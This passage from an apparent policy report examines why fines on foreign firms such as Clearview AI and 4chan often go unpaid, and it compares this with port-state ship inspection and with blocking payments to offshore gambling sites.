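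The complaint is a request for prosecutors to investigate, and they have not announced any charges, so PPC Land's headline about "criminal charges" is an overstatement. Even if Clearview's managers were convicted, they would not go to an Austrian prison as long as they stayed at home, because the United States generally extradites people only for conduct that is a serious crime in both countries. But a conviction could make it risky for them to travel to Vienna or Paris, which none of the fines has done.

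### Why courts do not collect other countries' fines

Courts often enforce foreign judgments between private parties. If a French court orders an American company to pay its French supplier, the supplier can usually take the judgment to an American court and collect. Fines are an old exception. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), courts could refuse to enforce a judgment if the purpose of the foreign law was to punish an offence against the public rather than to give a remedy to a person who had been wronged. Most American states have since written an exception for fines and penalties into their statutes on foreign judgments.

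The usual justification for this rule is that a fine is an act of government, so a court that collected a foreign fine would be helping to carry out another state's policy. If courts collected only some foreign fines, they would have to decide which foreign policies deserved help, and their own government might have to deal with the states they offended. British courts follow the same rule, so an American regulator that fined a British company with no American assets would face much the same problem as the ICO. Countries can agree by treaty to collect each other's fines, and EU members do so for some penalties, but no such treaty covers European privacy fines in the United States.

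The exception also explains why an individual's claim for damages might be easier to enforce in the United States than a regulator's fine. If a European won compensation from Clearview in a European court, an American court asked to enforce the award would not be collecting a penalty, though it could still refuse on free-speech grounds. Clearview does have to answer private claims in the United States. It agreed to settle a group of privacy suits there by giving the claimants a stake in the company, but a federal appeals court threw out the settlement in 2026, partly because its benefits looked "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

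### 4chan and the Online Safety Act

4chan, an American message board where people post anonymously, does have an audience in Britain, which fined it. It told advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month and that over 7 percent of its users were British, which suggests about 1.4 million people. It says it has no operations or equipment outside the United States. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, decided that the Online Safety Act applied to 4chan because of its British audience.

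In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its written assessment of the risk that users would come across illegal content, but 4chan sent nothing. In October Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring this request and another about its revenue, plus daily penalties of £100 that eventually came to £6,000. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records three more fines from March 2026: £450,000 for having no effective age check to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 for having no adequate risk assessment, and £20,000 for leaving required information out of its terms of service. Further daily penalties could have added at most £48,000 by 1 June. The total is therefore at most £594,000, far below the Act's maximum.

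4chan has not paid. When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000, the company's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

Suzanne Cater, Ofcom's director of enforcement, defended the policy by saying that companies anywhere in the world are "not allowed to sell unsafe toys to children in the UK" (Reason, 2026). This is a reasonable claim about what British law may cover, but the law is harder to enforce against websites because customs officers can't stop a web page at the port as they can a shipment of toys.

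### The American lawsuit and the shield bills

In August 2025, 4chan and the company behind Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They asked the court to declare, in effect, that Ofcom could not enforce the Act against them. They relied on free speech and on a US statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They also objected that Ofcom had sent its orders by email instead of using the treaty procedure for legal requests between the two countries.

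Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as a British government body, was immune from being sued in American courts. Its demands did not fall under the exception for commercial activity, because private businesses do not regulate. He said the companies were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

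Ofcom won, but the judge said it would most likely need an American court to collect the fines. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and he cited a 1995 decision that refused to enforce a British libel judgment for this reason. He added that courts do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties even if they are compatible with the Constitution. These comments do not bind a later court, and he did not decide whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights.

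The SPEECH Act of 2010 already bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the speaker would have lost under American law too. (Malta passed a law in 2023 to shield its gambling companies from certain foreign judgments.) Two bills before Congress in October 2026, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further. Byrne (2026), who promotes the GRANITE Act in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, writes that either bill would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom and let Americans sue foreign regulators over orders that restrict speech.

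4chan already seems well protected against having to pay, so such a law would add little protection. It would mainly discourage regulators from sending orders. But an American who won damages from Ofcom would have to find Ofcom assets to seize in the United States or persuade a British court to help, and would probably have as much trouble collecting as Ofcom has now.

### Refusing to pay and appealing

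*Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines on 11 providers under the Act, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 percent of that amount. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. If it has none, Ofcom may need investigators abroad just to find out who owns the company, because some providers have deliberately incorporated where the public register reveals little.

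Ireland's collection rate is even lower. The *Irish Independent* found in 2024 that the country's privacy authority had collected only a small fraction of five years' fines, and noyb's more recent figure for large firms is 0.6 percent. An Irish fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and an appeal can delay this for years. But the large technology companies that owe most of the money have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the authority should be able to collect if it wins. Ofcom may collect nothing from some of the small foreign sites it has fined, even if it wins every case.

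Companies with business in Britain tend to contest orders in court and then obey if they lose. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data about how they moderate content and lost (Law360, *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*). Reddit appealed against a £14.47 million fine from the ICO over children's data, but withdrew the appeal and must now pay in full (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*).

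A low collection rate can therefore mean that companies are defying a regulator or that its courts are slow. Both explanations apply to Clearview, which is appealing in Britain and refusing to pay in the other four countries. Some appeals also succeed, as OpenAI's did in Rome.

### What an unpaid fine can still do

A regulator may get some of what it wants without collecting a fine. In October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that nine of the fined providers had not paid. According to *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), four of the sites had geoblocked Britain and three were operating as before. The previous month Ofcom (2026) had announced a £730,000 fine on a pornography company that was by then using age checks, though the company may have introduced them because of the investigation rather than the fine.

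Byrne's own figures also suggest that open defiance is rare. He says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. But some orders may have required only information that was easy to provide, and a company that did not refuse may still have done very little.

Ofcom's stronger threat is a court order that cuts a site off from its payment companies, advertisers or British visitors. It had not obtained one against 4chan by October 2026, and Byrne says his client has "already priced that in". Under the current Act, Ofcom cannot obtain such an order just because a company has not paid a fine. A site that breaks the rules for a year and then geoblocks Britain can therefore leave its fine unpaid without risking a block. Ofcom has suggested that Parliament close this gap, mainly to deter other companies, since blocking a site that already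 refuses British visitors would change little for the public.

Enforcement against Clearview has most clearly affected its potential customers. Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the tool. Regulators can enforce penalties against their own country's police much more easily than against Clearview. By deterring customers this way, European regulators have largely kept Clearview out of their market, but its database still contains Europeans' faces.

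Unpaid fines would also become a problem if Clearview wanted to open a European office or if a company with business in Europe wanted to acquire it, so investors who hope for either should value it less. Such fines would probably matter a great deal to a company like OpenAI, which expects to sell everywhere. Clearview can do without Europe as long as American police keep buying, and its database has tripled since the British fine.

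## Ships under flags of convenience and inspection in port

Shipowners can choose which country's law governs their ships, and some of the countries they choose enforce very little. European governments have therefore jointly used their power to detain ships in port since 1982. Dutch inspectors, for example, can keep a defective ship in Rotterdam until the owner repairs it. A shipowner who wants to deliver grain to Rotterdam has to send a ship there, whereas Clearview AI can stay out of Europe and keep its customers.

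### Why owners register ships abroad

A merchant ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, called its flag state, and on the high seas it is subject almost entirely to that country's authority. A flag of convenience is the flag of a country with which the owner has little other connection. In 1922 an American company moved two passenger liners to the Panamanian flag so that they could keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. Owners who used such flags later mostly wanted lower taxes and the freedom to hire cheaper crews from anywhere, and some wanted to hide their ownership. The flag state earns fees from ships that may never visit it. An American company runs Liberia's registry from Virginia.

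Countries that register foreign-owned ships have "open registries", and most of the world's merchant fleet now sails under their flags. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, puts the world fleet's carrying capacity at 2.5 billion deadweight tons. Liberia registers 447 million of these, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 45 percent. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, compared with about 5,400 that fly Liberia's, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

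Open registries can perform well. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' trade association, scores flag states on 19 criteria, such as inspection results and treaty ratification. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark. Shipowners have an interest in favorable scores, but European inspectors' figures are broadly consistent with these.

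### What the law of the sea asks of flag states

The main rules are in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Article 91 lets each country set its own conditions for registering ships, but requires a "genuine link" between the country and the ship. Under Article 92, a ship may sail under only one flag and may not change it during a voyage unless its ownership or registration has really changed. Article 94 requires the flag state to control its ships effectively, which includes having qualified surveyors examine them and making sure their crews are competent.

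UNCLOS requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but it doesn't define the link or ban flags of convenience. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, published by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, explains that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively. In a 1999 case about the tanker *Saiga*, an international tribunal held that other countries cannot use the requirement to challenge a ship's registration. A country that believes a flag state is neglecting its ships can report the facts to that state, which must then investigate. If the investigation achieves nothing, the complaining country has few practical remedies at sea.

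Flag states also have a financial reason to be lenient. An owner who dislikes strict surveys can move the ship to another registry, and the flag state then loses the fees.

### The Paris Memorandum

Under port-state control, a country inspects foreign ships that enter its ports and detains them if necessary. The ports are part of the country's territory, so the country's officials have enforcement jurisdiction there and don't need the flag state's help.

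Eight North Sea countries agreed in 1978 to coordinate such inspections, mainly to check crews' living and working conditions. That March the supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and caused an enormous oil spill. The public outcry led to a broader agreement that also covered safety and pollution, according to IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*. Fourteen European countries signed it in January 1982. The resulting organisation, the Paris MoU, has 27 active members, including Canada, and suspended Russia in 2022. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) counts nine such regional agreements, which cover almost all maritime countries. The United States runs its own system.

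Members of the *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* check foreign ships against international conventions, rather than their own national standards, on matters such as fire safety, pollution and crew training. Each authority enforces only the conventions that its own country has joined, but it enforces them even against ships from countries that have not. Inspectors must give these ships "no more favourable treatment". Because the ships usually lack the certificates that a convention requires, inspectors examine them more closely and restrict their operation if they are not comparably safe. An owner therefore cannot avoid the conventions' standards in European ports by registering a ship in a country that has not joined them.

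### How inspectors choose a ship

Inspectors cannot search every ship thoroughly, so the Paris MoU gives each one a risk profile. Under the 2018 version of the rules, a ship with five or more of the following points counts as high-risk.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the black list | 1 or 2, depending on how bad its record is |
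| Classification society (the company that certifies the ship's condition) with a poor record | 1 |
| Operating company with a poor record | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

A 20-year-old oil tanker flying a flag from the worst part of the black list scores five even if inspectors have never found anything wrong with it. A ship counts as low-risk only if it has a good flag, a good operating company, a good classification society and a clean recent record of its own.

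A high-risk ship is due for inspection six months after its last one anywhere in the region, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36. Less frequent inspections save the owners of low-risk ships time and money, which helps a flag state with a good record attract them.

An inspector starts with the certificates and a walk around the ship, including the bridge, engine room and crew quarters. If the inspector finds signs of serious trouble, a more detailed inspection follows. High-risk ships get an expanded inspection from the start, as do older tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships.

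If a defect is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the inspector detains the ship. The ship may not sail until the owner removes the hazard, except to go to a repair yard under agreed conditions. The owner must pay for the inspection, and an appeal does not suspend the detention.

Detaining a ship is a far better sanction than fining a company with no local assets, because the port authority already holds the ship and doesn't have to collect anything abroad. The owner still has to pay for the repair, and also loses the ship's earnings while it sits in port. Suppose a ship earns $15,000 a day and needs a $60,000 repair. If the owner puts off the repair and the ship is then detained for ten days, the total cost is $210,000, before any inspection fees or claims from customers whose cargo is late. Putting off the repair could still be profitable if inspectors were unlikely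 to notice the defect.

Repeated detentions lead to a ban from every port in the region. Under the 2018 rules, a ship is banned if inspectors detain it more than twice within 24 months when its flag is on the grey list, or within 36 months when its flag is on the black list. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second at least 12 and the third at least 24. A further detention after the third ban leads to a permanent one. Changing a ship's flag or owner does not lift a ban, as Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (2025) explains in *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2*, a notice to the shipping industry. Members also ban ships that leave detention without permission or fail to arrive at the repair yard.

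This inspection system depends on THETIS, a shared database that the EU's maritime safety agency maintains. It combines port calls with inspection results and recalculates risk profiles daily. An inspector in Lisbon can see what a colleague in Gdańsk found the month before. Renaming a ship does little to hide its record, because it keeps the same IMO number for life.

### How the Paris MoU grades flags

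The Paris MoU grades a flag by comparing its detentions over three years with an allowed rate of 7 percent. For *N* inspections, the limits are:

*black-list limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)*

*white-list limit = 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)*

The square root measures how much the number of detentions would vary by chance if the true rate were 7 percent. The factor 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, so a flag with a true rate of 7 percent has about a one in 20 chance of being put on the black list. The 0.5 adjusts for detentions being counted in whole numbers.

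With 100 inspections, the expected number of detentions is 7 and the standard deviation is about 2.55. The limits are therefore 7 ± 4.7, or 2.3 and 11.7. A flag with 12 or more detentions goes on the black list, one with 3 to 11 on the grey list, and one with 2 or fewer on the white list.

The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) uses this formula for inspections from 2023 to 2025. It places 40 flags on the white list, 19 on the grey list and 10 on the black list. The limits below follow from the formula and match the published ones after rounding.

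| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | White-list limit | Black-list limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408.5 | 476.2 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 368.9 | 433.4 | White |
| Latvia | 174 | 8 | 4.6% | 6.1 | 18.2 | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | 10.6 | 25.0 | Black |

Latvia is on a worse list than Panama even though inspectors detained a smaller share of Latvia's ships. Latvia had only 174 inspections, so its low detention rate could be luck, while Panama had enough inspections to show that its true rate is probably below 7 percent. The method is statistically sound, but it favours large registries.

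For flags with fewer than 50 inspections, the white-list limit on detentions falls below zero, so none could meet it. Poland, with 43 inspections, and Canada, with 35, are on the white list anyway. Neither had any detentions, which the Paris MoU evidently accepts as sufficient. It doesn't grade flags with fewer than 30 inspections.

The allowed detention rate is also well above the average. In 2025, 4.18 percent of inspections led to detention (688 of 16,474), so a large registry can be clearly worse than average and still make the white list. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new grading method in July 2027.

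### Whether inspections make ships safer

Ships seem to be in better condition after an inspection. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used 4,080 observations from Sweden's maritime authority between 1996 and 2001. They estimated that the number of deficiencies had fallen by 63 percent in 874 cases where a ship was inspected again.

Some of this improvement might have happened anyway. Inspectors tend to choose ships that look bad, and a ship in unusually poor condition on one visit will often look better on the next. Owners who didn't want to make repairs could also have stopped sending their ships to Sweden, so those ships would be missing from the repeat inspections. The study could not include a comparison with uninspected ships, because nobody had counted the defects on them.

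The same economists, Mejia and colleagues, later examined 42,071 inspections in the Indian Ocean region from 2002 to 2009 and found that many defects came back. A ship with a fire or safety defect at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next, when the average chance was 36 percent. Problems with paperwork or management persisted less, perhaps because they are cheaper to fix. The oldest ships were the most likely to have the same kind of fire or safety defect again.

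It is harder to show that inspections prevent accidents. Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with three sources of accident data over six years. Using logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with other factors, they could measure an effect of inspections on very serious accidents, the category that includes deaths and total losses, but not on less serious ones. These may have causes that an inspector cannot see, or owners may not report them consistently. Mejia and colleagues add that nobody can observe the accidents that a repair prevented.

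In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre explains why the system can also change how flag states behave. She argues that competition between registries has not led to a race to the bottom, because governments, unions and industry bodies can deny badly regulated ships benefits that owners want, such as access to ports. Dockworkers and seafarers' unions have similar power when they refuse to handle ships without an acceptable labour agreement. Owners then have a reason to prefer a better flag, and registries have a reason to raise their standards.

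Panama's recent history fits this argument. It lost its place on the white list and regained it by screening new ships more strictly and checking risky ones before they reached ports in the Paris MoU region, according to The Maritime Executive. Its tonnage fell by about 5 percent over the same period. Panama evidently thought a better rating was worth turning some customers away.

Exclusion has not steadily improved the fleet, though. The detention rate rose from 2.99 percent in 2019 to 4.18 percent in 2025. The Paris MoU found no particular type of defect that explains the increase.

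### Classification societies and insurers

Private companies called classification societies do much of the routine checking. They set technical standards for ships and send surveyors to see that ships meet them. Many flag states also authorise these societies to issue the certificates that international conventions require. The shipowner pays the society and can switch to a more lenient one, so the same arbitrage problem arises.

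The Paris MoU also grades classification societies, by counting ship detentions for which a society was partly responsible. From 2023 to 2025, the Norway-based DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections. The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273 and received a low grade.

Insurers give shipowners a reason to use a good classification society. The twelve mutual insurers that form the International Group of P&I Clubs cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims such as oil spills. They generally require a ship to stay "in class" with an approved society. An owner whose ship loses its class may also lose its insurance, and banks and cargo owners may then refuse to deal with the ship. International conventions also require larger oil tankers to carry proof of insurance, which port inspectors can ask to see. These insurers are gatekeepers in Kraakman's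 sense, and they are also a chokepoint for most of the industry.

### Tankers that avoid the system

Shipowners who can do without Western ports and insurers can get around sanctions, as the trade in Russian oil has shown. In December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and Australia barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel. Traders responded by buying old tankers and running them through obscure companies, as others had already done to carry Iranian and Venezuelan oil. People call these tankers the "shadow fleet".

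Many tankers that carry Russian oil load in Russia and unload in India or China, passing the coasts of Denmark and France without entering a port there. Ships generally have a right of innocent passage through coastal waters, and the Paris MoU acknowledges that its regular inspections don't cover ships that make no port calls. Gabon's registry grew quickly after 2022 by taking on such tankers, but Paris MoU inspectors examined only two Gabonese ships in 2025, and Gabon has too few inspections to be on any of the Paris MoU's three lists. Inspectors detained only 2.7 percent of the oil tankers that did come to port in the region that year, well below the average for all ships, presumably because the worst tankers stayed away.

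Sanctions can make this problem worse. By the end of 2025 the EU had barred almost 600 listed ships from its ports. The bans make business harder for the ships' owners, but they also mean that EU inspectors will rarely board the ships.

The countries where the tankers load and unload could inspect them thoroughly in port. But Russia wants to sell the oil and its customers want to buy it, so neither has much reason to delay a delivery.

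Insurance is no longer a reliable check either. Owners who cannot get cover from the International Group buy it from little-known companies that may be unable to pay for a large spill. Norway's financial regulator found that one of them, Ro Marine, was selling insurance without a licence. If a tanker with such cover broke up in the Baltic, the coastal states and international compensation funds could have to pay most of the costs.

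Some tankers have no real flag. They claim a registration that the supposed flag state never granted, or use certificates from a fraudulent registry. *From flags of convenience to flags of deceit* describes real flag states that knowingly shelter such ships, and argues that other countries may refuse to recognise these flags. Refusal would remove protection that the *Saiga* ruling appears to give the ships, but a government could abuse the same power against ships from any country it disliked. The IMO is working on guidelines for ship registration, but according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) they will not be mandatory.

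A false flag is also a legal weakness. Article 110 of UNCLOS lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. Several governments have boarded tankers with doubtful flags:

- In April 2025 Estonia stopped the *Kiwala*, which seemed to have no valid flag, and held it for about two weeks while inspectors examined it.
- In September 2025 French forces boarded the *Boracay*, which claimed to be from Benin. They let it go within a week, but prosecutors charged its captain with refusing to obey orders.
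- In December 2025 American forces seized the *Skipper* off Venezuela. Guyana said that the tanker had been flying its flag falsely.
- In January 2026 American forces seized the *Marinera* in the North Atlantic after a chase of more than two weeks, during which it had registered in Russia.

The *Marinera*'s owners evidently hoped that Russia would protect the ship better than a false flag had. The United States seized it anyway, but smaller countries may hesitate. When Estonia tried to stop another tanker, the *Jaguar*, in May 2025, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace and the ship sailed on. Governments rarely board ships at sea because doing so requires armed forces and risks conflict. Members of the Paris MoU inspect about 45 ships a day in port.

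Port-state control works because a ship has to enter port to deliver its cargo, and the port state can then stop it from leaving. AI services rarely give a government that opportunity, and a company that lost one copy of its model could run another elsewhere. Proposals to certify AI as classification societies certify ships face the same difficulty, because a certificate matters most when someone can turn away those who lack one. Governments can more easily control things that a provider cannot easily copy or move, such as a data centre in the country or payments from local customers.

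## Offshore gambling and the blocking of payments

An offshore online casino takes deposits from customers abroad and pays out their winnings, so money must cross the border in both directions. The casino may be on an island whose government licenses it, but most of its customers use banks in their own countries. Since 2006, several governments have required banks and card networks by law to block payments to illegal gambling sites.

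### The American law of 2006

*The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009) reports that American gambling laws overlapped so much in the early 2000s that the legal status of online gambling was unclear. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which became law in October 2006, did not resolve this, because it leaves other federal and state laws to determine which bets are illegal. The Act makes it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept most forms of payment for illegal bets.

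The Act also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules for banks and payment companies. The two agencies could exempt payments that could not reasonably be identified and blocked. They issued the rules in November 2008, and banks had until June 2010 to comply.

Card payments are the easiest to block. A business that accepts cards needs an account with a bank, known as its acquirer, which assigns it a four-digit code for its line of business. The code for gambling is 7995. When a customer enters a card number, the acquirer sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The request includes the business's code and indicates that the sale is online. The issuing bank can automatically refuse every online payment with code 7995 without knowing anything about the website.

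The current rule, in eCFR's *§ 233.6 Non-exclusive examples of policies and procedures*, accepts such a system if the card network also tests whether merchants use the right codes and looks for suspicious payment volumes. But blocking payments by code can also stop legal ones, because code 7995 covers legal gambling too. When New Jersey licensed online casinos in 2013, many banks declined card payments to them. The card networks later introduced separate codes for licensed sites.

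Cheques and bank transfers carry no merchant code, so banks have to question their business customers instead. A customer that might be running an online casino must certify that it isn't, or produce a licence or a lawyer's opinion that its gambling is legal. For wire transfers, the Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities* puts the duty on the bank that receives the money, which is usually abroad if the payment is going to an offshore casino.

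### Those who left and those who stayed

PartyGaming, 888 and Sportingbet, all listed on the London stock exchange, stopped taking American bets within days of the Act. PartyGaming earned most of its revenue in the United States and lost more than half its market value in one day. These companies left years before the rules for banks took effect, so blocked payments can't explain their decision. American police had arrested executives of two London-listed betting companies travelling through the country that summer and autumn, and the new Act made the risk of prosecution clearer.

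PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker, which were privately owned, stayed and took over many of the customers. Absolute Poker announced that Congress had "no control over" its payment transactions.

According to prosecutors in the US Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011), most American banks would not process the companies' payments, so the companies hired middlemen who opened accounts in the names of invented online shops. A deposit at a poker site would appear as a purchase of jewellery or golf balls. In a May 2009 document, PokerStars acknowledged that it used whatever names "the processor can get approved by the bank".

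Banks found and closed many of these accounts, so by late 2009 PokerStars and Full Tilt had begun to look for banks that would knowingly process the payments. They and their middlemen approached small banks in financial trouble and offered to invest in them. The vice chairman of SunFirst Bank in Utah allegedly agreed to process payments in return for a $10 million investment in the bank, for a stake of more than 30 percent, and a $20,000 "bonus" for himself.

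On 15 April 2011 prosecutors charged eleven people, including the founders of all three companies. They froze about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, seized five internet domain names and sought at least $3 billion. One of the middlemen, Ryan Lang, pleaded guilty the next year to helping deceive banks about hundreds of millions of dollars in payments (US Department of Justice, 2012). PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million, some of which went to repay Full Tilt's customers.

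The penalties listed in the charges help explain why payment blocking was a bigger threat to gambling companies than it may seem. Taking illegal bets carried up to five years in prison, but conspiring to deceive banks carried up to 30. Once banks blocked payments openly identified as gambling, a company that wanted to stay in the market had to deceive them, which was a much more serious crime and one that other countries were more likely to help investigate.

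Prosecutors returned two of the domain names under agreements that barred American deposits but let PokerStars and Full Tilt continue to serve players elsewhere, according to the US Department of Justice. An independent monitor was to check compliance. Keeping its other markets gave PokerStars a good reason to pay, which Clearview AI lacks in Europe.

Other offshore sites, such as Bovada, continued to serve Americans. Several bills before Congress would have licensed online gambling companies instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act and Its Implementing Regulations* (2009) describes one that covered only games of skill such as poker and chess. None of the bills passed, and the states began to license sites themselves.

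### Antigua's victory at the World Trade Organization

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, had built an industry on taking American bets. In 2003 it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about older American laws that restricted this business. The United States had promised under a trade agreement to open its market for "recreational services". It argued that it had never meant to include gambling, but the WTO's appeal body ruled in 2005 that the promise covered gambling.

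The appeal body accepted that a country may restrict gambling to protect public morals. But American law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that it treated foreign companies equally.

Antigua sought $3.4 billion and the United States proposed $500,000, according to Education International's *U.S. Faces Penalty in GATS Gambling Dispute* (2008). In December 2007 the arbitrators awarded $21 million a year. They chose a low figure because they assumed the United States could have complied by opening only horse-race betting.

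The award allowed Antigua to withdraw trade benefits worth that amount, but did not oblige the United States to pay anything. Because Antigua is so small, restricting American services would mostly have hurt its own people. The WTO therefore allowed it to suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights instead, as IP-Watch's *WTO Antigua to retaliate against US by suspending IP rights protection* (2013) explains. In principle, Antigua could have sold American films without paying their owners. It repeatedly threatened to use this power but had not done so by 2017. By then the United States owed it some $200 million and had offered about $2 million, according to IP-Watch's *US misrepresentations called Antigua online gambling case* (2017).

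Meanwhile, the United States moved to withdraw its promise on gambling and compensated larger trading partners with access to other markets. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the dispute as pending. The law favored Antigua, but the country had almost no leverage over the United States.

### Norway and Australia

Norway has banned payments to unlicensed gambling companies since 2010. Only the state-owned Norsk Tipping and the horse-betting company Norsk Rikstoto may offer the main forms of online gambling. Foreign companies initially got around the ban by disguising who received the money, and Norwegians were still spending about 6 billion kroner with them in 2019, according to the trade site Affiverse's *Norway* (2019).

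Norway tightened the ban in January 2020. Its gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet, now looks for the accounts gambling companies use and orders banks to stop payments to those account numbers. An official says in IAGR's *The fight against illegal online gambling* that many foreign payment companies left the market after receiving information about the ban or copies of these orders.

Kindred, a betting group that served Norwegians through its Maltese subsidiary Trannel, resisted longer. In 2022 Norway's media authority told the five largest television distributors to block advertisements by Trannel and another Maltese company, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Lotteritilsynet also imposed a daily fine of 1.2 million kroner. It paused the fine when Trannel said it would comply, according to iGB Affiliate's *Lotteritilsynet halts daily fines as Kindred stops targeting Norway*.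 Trannel had to close its Norwegian domains, refuse new Norwegian customers and stop advising people how to evade the payment ban.

The regulator also wanted evidence that every card payment to or from Norway carried the correct merchant code, according to Vixio's *Kindred Appeal Loss Means It Must Prove It Has Exited Norway*. Kindred therefore had to help Norwegian banks recognise the payments they were supposed to refuse.

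Several other foreign companies left in 2023. The regulator took this as proof that "regulation is working", but SBC News' *Lottstift details Norway withdrawals but operators offer differing views* (2023) reports that the companies disputed its account.

Australia, which licenses online bookmakers but bans online casinos, started with warnings and site blocking. Its communications regulator, ACMA, has enforced stricter rules since 2017. More than 65 companies had left by the time ACMA announced site blocking in November 2019, and the government had put their directors on a border alert list, according to OzSpeedTest's *ACMA to use s313 to block illegal offshore gambling sites*.

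The easiest gains seem to have come early. By May 2022 internet providers had blocked 481 sites and over 160 services had withdrawn, according to ACMA (2022). By July 2026 the totals were 1,774 sites and over 230 services, according to ACMA's *Latest illegal online gambling websites blocked* (2026). Withdrawals therefore slowed from about three a month to between one and two, while blocks rose from about 16 a month to 26. The remaining companies seem harder to deter, and some of the blocked sites are probably existing casinos that moved to new addresses.

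Traffic to the ten largest blocked sites had fallen by 95 percent by June 2021, according to iGaming Capital's *Australian regulator issues blocking orders against affiliates masquerading as reviewers*. The figure does not show how many players moved to other sites.

ACMA has since looked for more effective ways to intervene. It wrote to 63 companies whose games appeared on one large operator's illegal sites. ACMA (2025) reported that 27 promised to comply and took action, and seven more removed or geoblocked their games. ACMA also asks hosts and domain registrars to take sites down, because people can't reach a casino at a domain it has lost, even with a VPN.

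Illegal gambling sites had begun to take deposits through PayID, an Australian system for instant bank transfers. PayID works only between Australian accounts, so these offshore sites were using banks inside the country. *Australia introduces new guidance to cut off payments to illegal gambling sites* (Evans, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks, digital wallets and other payment companies must take "reasonably practicable" steps to stop money reaching illegal gambling sites.

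| | Norway | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Legal online casino | Yes, from the state company | No |
| Duty on banks | Since 2010, tightened in 2020 | From January 2027 |
| Sites blocked | 238 by March 2026, under a power that began in January 2025 | 1,774 by July 2026, since November 2019 |
| Withdrawals | 72 sites geoblocked Norway or otherwise complied after a notice | Over 230 services since 2017 |
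| Estimated offshore share in 2025 | 31% of revenue from competing games (regulator) | 36% of online gambling (industry-commissioned) |

The Australian share comes from H2 Gambling Capital (2025), which estimated that Australians lose A$3.9 billion a year to illegal sites. Responsible Wagering Australia, which represents licensed bookmakers, paid for the research. H2 attributes these losses to Australia's ban on online casinos and on betting during matches, and bookmakers would profit if the government lifted the ban.

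The firm's estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. The Drop's *Illegal offshore gambling could cost economy $3B over 5 years* reports that in 2023 the firm valued the offshore market at A$1.1 billion. Two years later the firm said the market had "more than doubled" since 2019 to A$3.9 billion, which would make the 2019 market larger than its 2023 figure. It presumably changed what it counted between the two estimates.

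### Measuring the licensed share

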